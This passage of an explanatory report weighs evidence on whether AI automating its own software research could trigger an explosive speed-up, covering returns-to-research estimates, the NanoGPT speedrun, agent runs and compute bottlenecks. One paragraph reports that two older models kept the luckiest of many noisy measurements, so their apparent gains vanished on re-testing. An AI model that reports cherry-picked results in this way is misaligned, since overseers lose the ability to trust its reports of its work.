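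For language models, counting a company's staff and chips instead of publications lowers the central estimate from 1.9 to about 1.

### What these values imply for the pace of progress

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if AI did all the research, r kept its estimated value and no other bottleneck appeared. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged over the three fields, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software would raise the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

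By then, software would be a few hundred times better than at the start. The equation reaches its singularity only two months later, so the tenfold speed-up comes near the end of the period for which anyone could trust the model.

The 17-month estimate also depends on an average λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should keep λ below 1. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about three years if λ is 0.6. Steady growth in the historical data is enough to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not which of these times is right.

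With r = 0.96, the estimate from OpenAI's figures, and no duplication, each doubling would take only 3% longer than the one before. With r = 3, towards the top of Forethought's first range, the acceleration would be easy to notice. If the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Record times on eight fixed chips

All of these estimates come from periods when hardware was growing quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, every timed run instead uses the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips. Entrants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In May 2024, the starting program took 45 minutes.

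The contest keeps the chips and the target fixed, so halving the training time amounts to doubling the software's efficiency. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) lists the record times used to calculate the gains below. Each gain is the old time divided by the new time, minus 1. The last row uses the 1.43-minute time from METR's April 2026 review of the contest's history.

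| Records | Period | Time at end (minutes) | Successive gains (%) | Average gain per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | May–Nov 2024 | 7.2 | 43, 26, 12, 47, 16, 9, 11, 32, 5, 8 | 20% |
| 12–21 | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | 2.93 | 43, 8, 6, 12, 4, 6, 5, 8, 5, 2 | 9.4% |
| 22–31 | Jan–Sept 2025 | 2.66 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 2.4, 1.2, 1.6, 0.2, 3.0, 0.5, 2.3 | 1.3% |
| 32–41 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 2.35 | 1.2, 2.3, 0.7, 0.8, 1.3, 0.5, 0.3, 1.2, 3.8, 0.6 | 1.3% |
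| 42–77 | Oct 2025–Mar 2026 | 1.43 | – | 1.4% |

The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21 and later re-ran that record with newer software, so the third row starts from the new time of 3.014 minutes. Some of the smallest gains are doubtful. Records 22 to 25 probably missed the target narrowly, with a loss of 3.281, but the organisers kept them because they attributed the miss to an earlier change of their own.

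The first three halvings of the training time took 3, 4 and 4 records, the fourth took 16, and the fifth took about 50. The gain per record shrank by a factor of about fifteen and then levelled off at about 1.4%. If it stays there, the next halving will also take about 50 records, rather than three times as many, as the rise from 16 to 50 might suggest.

The origin of the ideas explains much of the early decline. METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and inventions 1.6 times. Together, these gains account for most of the overall 31-fold speed-up. Nearly all of the first 20 records imported or adapted existing work. The main exception was Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights during training, which developers later used in much larger models. A third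 of the later records were inventions.

The large early gains came mostly from catching up with published research, so they provide little evidence of how quickly *new* ideas get harder to find. The later gains are better evidence. They come from a long run of mostly small changes and show no clear decline in over a year.

Progress per month was much less regular. It averaged about 40% a month up to January 2025, under 2% for the next seven months and around 10% from then to March 2026. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, then fell by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a LessWrong post from October 2025. Just before the improvement resumed, a graph of monthly progress would have looked convincingly like a plateau.

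### More contributors, or more hours

Returns could still be diminishing despite a steady gain per record if each record took more work. The number of contributors grew from nine in a February 2025 copy of *Modded-NanoGPT* to 23 that October, and METR counted 36 by March 2026. Over those 13 months, the number of contributors roughly quadrupled while software slightly more than doubled. If headcount measured effort, r would be only about 0.5.

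But a list of all past contributors is a poor measure of how much work people are doing. One person is named on nine of the twenty records from 22 to 41. In a comment under the LessWrong post, a contributor wrote that most of the 20% improvement came from their own ideas, and that they had been looking at language models for only six months, in their free time.

METR (2026) tried to measure hours of labour instead, in a second study published in July. Interviews with two prolific contributors implied that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour, worth about $2,400. A language model's estimates of the work behind each record gave a similar figure. Both sources suggested that the effort per record had stayed roughly constant since January 2025. METR found this somewhat surprising because it expected the effort to rise. It describes the estimates as highly uncertain.

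Taken at face value, the figure implies strong returns. If every 16 hours of work bring another 1%, software grows exponentially with cumulative effort, and r equals the total hours so far divided by about 1,600, so it rises as effort accumulates. The speed-up from 3 minutes to 1.43 minutes alone would have taken roughly 1,200 hours, so r would be near 1 or above it, depending on how much work went into the earlier records. Including failed attempts by people who never set a record would change the estimate again, but nobody knows how many there were.

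The contest does not reproduce a self-improving AI. The finished model is too small to help with research, so a faster training run does not produce better researchers. The timed run always uses eight chips, but entrants may use as many as they like to search for improvements.

### Agents that improve a training run

AI agents have also set records. METR's April review lists four records that the organisers credited jointly to an agent and a human. *Aster* (2026), a paper about one of these agents, gives speed-ups of 1.3% for Hiverge's system, 0.9% for the Locus system and 1.6% for Aster. Aster needed eight iterations to cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by making the program use memory more efficiently. The fourth agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Wang (2026) reported that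 in June an AI system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of 3.1%.

These gains are about as large as the ones humans made in the same period, and they don't shrink over time. However, they come from different systems, each of which started from the latest human record. The companies did not disclose how much computation the four earlier agents used or how many of their attempts failed.

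Longer runs by a single agent are more informative about returns. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. They could change only the optimizer (the method that updates the model's weights), the training schedules, the initial weights and some other settings. After about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. This is a 2% reduction in steps, with about 7,000 chip-hours used for each 1%.

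In its July study, METR started six agents from record 78 (85.56 seconds) and plotted their progress against spending. It compared them with human researchers using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below this budget.

The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR re-tested the final programs, because the models had kept the luckiest of many noisy measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but at METR's rate for humans of $2,500 for each 1% gain, even a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a gain of only about 1.2%. METR thought its setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, but it doubted that a cheaper setup would raise the maximum speed-up.

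Human gains held roughly steady from record to record, while each agent's gains levelled off within a single run. METR explains the difference by comparing research to picking apples, where an agent quickly picks the ones it can reach. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the total gain, because the first run has already found the improvements the agent can make, though a better agent could find more.

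These runs show that returns to more work by the *same* agent can fall much faster than returns to human research. A plateau in one run does not show that self-improvement would stop, because the agents were improving a tiny language model and not themselves. No better agent ever took over the work. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since these runs.

### Is headcount a good measure of effort?

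Almost every estimate of r uses a count of people or publications, and the result depends on which ones are included. Chan and colleagues note that a narrow definition of a field leaves out neighbouring fields that contribute ideas, while a broad one includes people who contribute nothing. For example, language models use "residual connections", which owe much to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill's count of publications on language would miss that work, and their figures for OpenAI miss everything the company learned from academic research.

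Because the formula uses only growth rates, counting too few people biases r only if the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. If so, total effort grew more slowly than measured effort, and the true r is higher than the estimate. Erdil and colleagues make a similar point about young fields, where narrow counts start from almost nothing and so can grow much faster than broad ones.

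Ideally, researchers would use whichever measure of research effort best predicts progress. In practice, often no measure significantly improved on a model with λ = 0, in which research effort has no effect on progress. Research effort clearly does affect progress, so the frequent failure to reject this model shows how little can be learned about r from a short and noisy history. When an estimate of r has a narrow interval, much of that precision therefore comes from the assumptions behind it.

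### Which efficiency figure?

The estimates of software progress are no more certain. In computer vision, OpenAI found that the computation needed to train a classifier to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The r of 1.4 is based on a halving time of nine months. If the growth in researchers is the same, a halving time of 16 months reduces r to about 0.8.

For language models, Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Combined with Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's staff and computing power, that interval gives values of r from 0.5 to 1.4. The 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use would give 1.6. OpenAI's r can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on the doubling time used.

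Even the speedrun model, whose code is public, has no agreed figure for total improvement. METR cites estimates of a 707-fold reduction in training time on fixed hardware and a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019. The first estimate includes gains from techniques that let the same chips do more calculations per second. Estimates of efficiency progress at the frontier also differ by about a factor of ten. They are the largest source of uncertainty in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, whose central estimate of efficiency returns is 1.07.

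Forethought replies that efficiency figures leave out much progress, so correcting them should usually raise r. Most exclude improvements made after the main training run. They also miss abilities that older systems lacked no matter how much compute they used.

Chan and colleagues point out that the number of AI researchers a set of chips can run depends on how efficiently a finished model runs, but the existing estimates for AI use the efficiency of training. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

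It is also unclear how much of the measured progress came from new algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it might come from better data, and that much of the rest might come from a few changes that help larger models more. The speedrun uses fixed data, so it excludes gains from better data, and its model is too small to show gains that depend on scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a LessWrong post, calls the speedrun a "fascinating model organism" for algorithmic progress but mentions that it misses the effects of scale and that entrants tend to exploit the benchmark.

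Some gains from the speedrun carry over to larger models. In January 2025, when the recipe trained the small model 15 times faster than at the start, Jordan and colleagues scaled it up to a model almost three times the size, which trained 12 times faster than its own baseline. An earlier version, about 3.5 times faster on the small model, made a 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.5 times cheaper to train. Most of the gain therefore carried over at these sizes, but frontier models are far larger.

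### How far a local estimate extends

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only the range of research effort it was measured over. Economists built the growth equation for whole economies, where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill object to using it when the number of AI researchers could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, some discoveries have to come before others, and experiments take time to run. The missing limit affects how fast progress speeds up more clearly than whether it speeds up. In a model that limits parallel work, progress can still accelerate, but not as abruptly.

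Returns might also change as software improves. Forethought defends extrapolation by pointing to computing hardware, where an earlier report by Tom Davidson found that each doubling of cumulative research spending had halved the cost of computation about seven times. The figure for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022 was about five. Both figures may be overestimates, but they suggest that high returns can persist through many doublings. They don't show that returns to AI software will also persist, especially near the limit of what fixed hardware can run.

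The models also treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers, though Ho and Whitfill doubt that even unlimited copies of GPT-2 would accomplish much. If research depends strongly on intelligence, smarter AI could raise r well above the estimates. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r if intelligence is also the output that matters. The historical data do not show which effect is larger.

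Together, these objections suggest that the published intervals are too narrow, because an interval calculated from one measure of effort and one measure of efficiency leaves out the disagreement about which measures to use. The objections do not favour a value below 1 over a value above it.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical analysis of the same historical data will add little, and that experiments would now be more useful. They propose three kinds of experiment.

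The first experiment would measure how much software progress comes from data. Experimenters would train models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, changing only one at a time. Historical comparisons cannot separate the two effects well, because developers usually changed both at once. If better data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

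A second experiment would assign computing budgets to researchers at random and record how much each group improved an algorithm. Random assignment matters because well-funded laboratories may also attract better researchers, so simply comparing laboratories could not separate the effect of more chips from the effect of better researchers. If groups with small budgets improved the algorithm nearly as much as groups with large ones, fixed hardware would be less of an obstacle.

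The third experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn a great deal from small experiments. But testing this at the frontier would take as much computing power as a frontier training run, which only a few companies could afford.

The speedrun could serve as a cheaper test. METR suggests starting agents from a chosen point in the contest's history and comparing their progress with what people achieved from the same point, as its July study did with record 78. A recent record may already include the improvements that agents find most easily, but starting from an old one lets an agent repeat later solutions that were in its training data. METR would also like an experiment comparing people working with and without AI help, because people and AI together might do better than either alone.

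AI companies could supply some of the missing data without running experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring these companies to report standard measures of AI research. To estimate r, outsiders would need to know how a company divides its research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Publication counts don't show this breakdown, and Ho and Whitfill had to guess part of it for OpenAI.

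## Research inputs that better software does not replace

Better software may not multiply everything a company's research budget buys, so how the company divides that budget matters. In the simple loop, twice as many AI researchers do twice the research. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and some of the work may still need people. If chips or people are scarce, twice as many AI researchers do less than twice the research, and an r above 1 may no longer be enough for progress to accelerate.

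### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let K be the computing power available for experiments and L the labour of researchers, human or artificial, with both equal to 1 today. The standard formula with a constant elasticity is

research speed = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and w is the weight on computing power. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are *complements*, which means that each is worth little without the other. To find the ceiling, hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. L^ρ then shrinks to zero, and research speed approaches w^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could make research only 32 times as fast as today.

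The table gives research speed for equal weights and a fixed amount of computing power.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The ceiling limits the speed of research. Software keeps improving after research reaches that limit, but the percentage gains shrink as ideas get harder to find, as they would for a human team of fixed size.

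Percentage gains can start to shrink long before research gets close to the ceiling. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if r, multiplied by the percentage that 1% more labour adds to research speed, is above 1. With equal weights, 1% more labour adds 0.5% today, so r has to be above 2. Automation might raise labour a thousandfold, which is roughly the gap between the thousands of researchers at a frontier company and the millions that Chan and colleagues estimate its chips could run. If ρ is −0.2, that increase makes research ten times as fast, but another 1% of labour then adds only 0.2%, so r has to be above 5 for progress to keep accelerating. If ρ is −0.4, r has to be above 16. Automation could therefore bring a large one-off jump in speed and then a slowdown.

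### A number borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch AI's researchers, who produced some of the main estimates of r, have also argued that the need for experiments could stop the loop. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says that the simple model of the loop overstates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments that better software doesn't make much cheaper. It also notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

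Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* turned this warning into a prediction. Among the kinds of software Epoch AI had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI took this as a sign that experiments matter, but conceded that it didn't show to what extent researchers could do without them. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI wrote that, at that value, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

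Epoch AI did not publish the calculation, but the formula can produce a similar result. With equal weights, ρ = −0.4 and a generous r of 3, progress stops accelerating once labour has grown 5.7-fold. With ρ = −0.2, it stops accelerating at 32-fold. If r is 2 or less, progress never accelerates.

Epoch AI also argued that software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment had already automated much of research without dramatically speeding up science. This argument is weaker for AI research now than when Epoch AI made it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, so most of the automation of coding there is very recent.

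In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts the arithmetic behind the ceiling but not the value of ρ taken from economics. He was told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100. These estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

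Most of the estimates also measure substitution over a short period, such as a year. Over longer periods substitution looks easier, and σ = 1 describes long-run economic growth well. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. He adds that enough of them could, in principle, replace the chips entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This is impossible in practice, but it means that the formula's hard ceiling can't be right in the extreme case.

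Factory data also measure the number of workers, not how clever they are or how fast they think. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is more than the 5.7-fold ceiling for ρ = −0.4, which is supposed to hold for unlimited numbers of researchers of any quality. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the ceiling is right, their median is too high.

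Davidson himself finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With abundant labour, a company could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the failing ones early and optimise every part of its code. Most of these options aren't available to a washing-machine factory. He also objects that the formula assumes the most constrained part of research limits the whole. If there are several routes to better AI, researchers can take whichever depends least on computing power.

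He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of an explosion despite limited computing power at 10–40%. An explosion here means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year on the same hardware. He thinks the exact value of ρ within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Judging by the table, it matters earlier. With 1,000 times the labour, research is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0, and the r needed for further acceleration is 2. If ρ is −0.2, research is 10 times as fast and the r needed is 5.

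### How four companies spent their money

AI companies' spending also provides evidence. If computing power and researchers were strong complements, these companies would have had little reason to buy much more computing power when it became cheap, and staff would have taken up a growing share of their budgets. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

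Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs that gets the research done. In that case,

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

Suppose the price of computing power halves while wages stay the same. A company with σ = 0.5 buys 41% more computing power per employee, so it spends a smaller share of its budget on it. A company with σ = 2 buys four times as much per employee as before, so it spends a larger share of its budget on it.

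Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought a great deal of it. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

They then tried a different definition of the scarce input. Larger models may need larger experiments, so they counted how many experiments close to the size of the frontier model a company could run:

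E = x × (research compute / training compute)

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of the size of the frontier model is as informative as a full-size run, x is 1,000. Training runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper, but the companies paid for them anyway. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this theory, so the estimate is most naturally read as a σ of about zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

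The contrast persisted in most of the checks. With data from 2020 onwards only, the two estimates were 1.49 and −0.77, and for DeepMind alone they were 2.30 and −0.01. However, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the estimate based on total computing power fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would in theory limit research to about 300 times today's speed, which still allows an enormous speed-up.

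Both definitions have problems. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if total computing power were the right input. The estimate for near-frontier experiments relies on a news report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training compute. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to a crude assumption that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

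### What σ does to the threshold

Whitfill and Wu also worked out when software growth becomes explosive if AI can replace human researchers completely and hardware is fixed. In terms of r, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the simple loop.
- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − w) × r must be above 1, where w is again the weight on computing power.
- If σ is below 1, the difficulty parameter β must be negative, so that improvements get *easier* to find as software gets better.

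They find a negative β implausible because it would let a human team of constant size produce an explosion without AI. A σ below 1 therefore rules out a lasting explosion for practical purposes, but it still allows a temporary acceleration.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w). Adding labour can then raise research speed without limit, but each 1% increase in labour raises it by only (1 − w)%. Ho and Whitfill applied this case to their own estimates of r. In a competitive market, the weight on computing power, w, should equal its share of research spending, which they guessed to be between 59% and 75%. They used two thirds, which leaves labour a weight of one third, so they divided every estimate by three. Their central values of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and the 0.96 from OpenAI's figures becomes 0.32. The upper ends of their 90% intervals also fall below 1, except for language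 models, where 3.21 becomes 1.07.

Forethought halves its range for r, from 1 to 4 down to 0.5 to 2, to account for fixed hardware. This has the same effect as giving hardware a weight of one half. The threshold for the unadjusted r is 2 with that weight and 3 with a weight of two thirds. Most estimates of r for AI software are below both thresholds.

### Do experiments get cheaper too?

All of these conditions assume that better software supplies more researchers but no more experiments. Davidson considers this a mistake, because the scarce input is the number of experiments rather than computing power itself. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many experimental models of a given ability. In the constant-elasticity formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever σ is, so the threshold returns to r =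 1. Forethought had similarly noted in its earlier report that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient.

This reply works only if researchers can keep experimenting on models of the same ability. An algorithm that halves the cost of a small training run may also halve the cost of the largest one. If a company uses the saving to train a better frontier model, it cannot run more near-frontier experiments than before, because the improvement cancels out of the ratio E. For this reason, Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They read the limited data as ruling out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they think nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that way.

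Davidson argues that a shortage of near-frontier experiments need not hold back algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell considerably. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he says, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it did not. But the number of researchers grew over the same years, which could have made up for the missing experiments. That would still mean that labour can replace some experiments, but not that it could replace them a thousand times over.

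A team at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. They found that the largest past algorithmic advances could not just be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate them. There is at least one counterexample. The Muon optimizer succeeded in the NanoGPT speedrun, on a tiny model and eight chips, before developers used it in much larger models.

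Better extrapolation from small experiments would also help. Whitfill and Wu treat x as a constant in their conditions, which is reasonable if AI researchers are no better than people at predicting a large training run from a small one. If x rose as AI improved, the same chips would yield more and more useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research could plausibly improve the methods.

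A company could also stop trying to advance the frontier for a while and use each improvement to train and run AI of the same ability with less compute. The compute needed for its experiments at that level would fall at the same rate. The number of AI researchers would then grow explosively, while their intelligence stayed the same. The question of scale would return when the company used this workforce to build more capable AI.

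An Epoch AI newsletter that argues for timelines of several decades rejects a software-only singularity mostly because of two bottlenecks, computing power for experiments and real-world data. Real-world data may be the smaller problem for AI research, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result entirely on a computer. Chan and colleagues expect more difficulty in fields such as biology, where feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive. Software progress could then continue while the resulting AI improves quickly in some fields and slowly in others.

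### Work that only people can do

Even with unlimited experiments, AI systems might be unable to do part of a researcher's job. According to Chan and colleagues, AI working with only high-level human supervision did 1% of the research and development work at Anthropic in March 2026 and 26% by August. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

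The usual growth equation does not account for such tasks. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this equation, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

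Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can improve in *capability*, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and in *efficiency*, which is the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing a task better with the same computing power counts as a gain in efficiency, because the model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

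Let u be the share of tasks that only people can do, L the number of human researchers, and X the labour that the company's chips supply, measured in human researchers. The company assigns people and AI to tasks in the most productive way. However it does so, its research capacity cannot exceed either of these two limits:

L / u^(1/(1−σ)) and L + X

In this model, σ is the elasticity between research tasks, not between researchers and experiments. Its central value is 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from an economic model of automation.

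The limit that contains u describes the human bottleneck. If AI did half the tasks and the human researchers concentrated on the other half, unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity to about 6 times what the people could do alone, assuming σ = 0.61. The limit is about 35 times if only a quarter of the tasks need people, and about 370 times if only a tenth do. If u stopped falling, greater efficiency would move research capacity towards this limit but not beyond it. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks whose productivity doesn't rise come to dominate the total cost.

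The other limit, L + X, is the number of human researchers plus the number whose work the chips can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and its chips can do the work of another 1,000. Even if AI learned to do every task, the company would have the equivalent of only 2,000 researchers, because greater capability would spread the same AI labour over more tasks without adding to it. A research population of fixed size can't sustain exponential growth when ideas get harder to find, so efficiency has to improve too.

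On fixed hardware, a lasting explosion therefore requires both limits to rise fast enough. Tadepalli defines a return for each:

- The efficiency return is the number of times that AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles.
- The capability return is the number of times that the human-bottleneck limit doubles when cumulative research doubles.

The capability return and the efficiency return both have to be above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines how progress changes. A very high capability return can't make up for an efficiency return of 0.9.

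### Measuring efficiency and capability

The efficiency return is the ratio of output growth to input growth. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (a factor of 2.5) and research staff at frontier companies at 0.86 (a factor of 2.4), which gives a ratio of 1.07.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17, which comes from the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other three estimates concern training and get a sixth each: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for language-model improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. Without the last figure, which is an outlier, the average would be about 1.08 and the return about 1.26.

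Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far it has automated each, but has released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none longer.

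The calculation has four steps:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a continuous rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more training compute, which would stop growing on fixed hardware. This leaves 0.89 a year.
3. In METR's set of tasks, the working hours in long tasks thin out in such a way that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The human-only share therefore shrinks at 1.31 times the rate at which the horizon grows, or about 1.16 a year. On fixed hardware, it would fall by more than two thirds every year.
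4. Dividing by the growth of research staff and by 1 − σ gives a capability return of about 3.45.

Each doubling of cumulative research would then cut the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raise the human-bottleneck limit 11-fold.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
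|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. In 37%, only efficiency improves too slowly for one, in 7% only capability does, and in the remaining 7% both do. Tadepalli does not regard the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

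The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The finding that capability is unlikely to be the bottleneck is sensitive to two assumptions behind the central estimate of 3.45 for the capability return. The first is that each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work. That figure is fitted to the 15 tasks in the sample that took people more than four hours, none of which took longer than 18.5 hours. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. The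 second assumption is that tasks can partly replace each other. If they can't at all (σ = 0), the return also falls to about 1.4, even with the original 60% figure. With both changes, it is about 0.5.

Task length may also be the wrong measure of what AI can't do. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much of research lacks. Choosing a research direction might remain human work however long AI's time horizon became. But the model could underestimate AI that chose directions better than any person, because it counts superhuman judgement only as greater efficiency on one task. The model doesn't apply to full automation either, since it always leaves some work that only humans can do. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, but they know of no data on which tasks will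 stay difficult.

The simulations also leave out computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli states. The only chips in his model are those that run AI researchers, so the 49% assumes that these researchers can always run the experiments they need. His figures give some idea of how much this could matter. If research input includes computing power for experiments, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, it grew at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency return drops from 1.07 to 0.8. Even the 0.8 comes from years when the supply of chips was growing rapidly.

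### The strength of the loop today

Researchers can also estimate how much today's AI speeds up research while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities of these two effects. Acceleration sustains itself only if this product exceeds the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A shortage of human labour, or of chips for experiments or for running AI, would weaken the effect of capability on research.

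Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups engineers report imply a figure of about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The researchers describe this as a rough calculation and see ample evidence that the figure has been rising recently.

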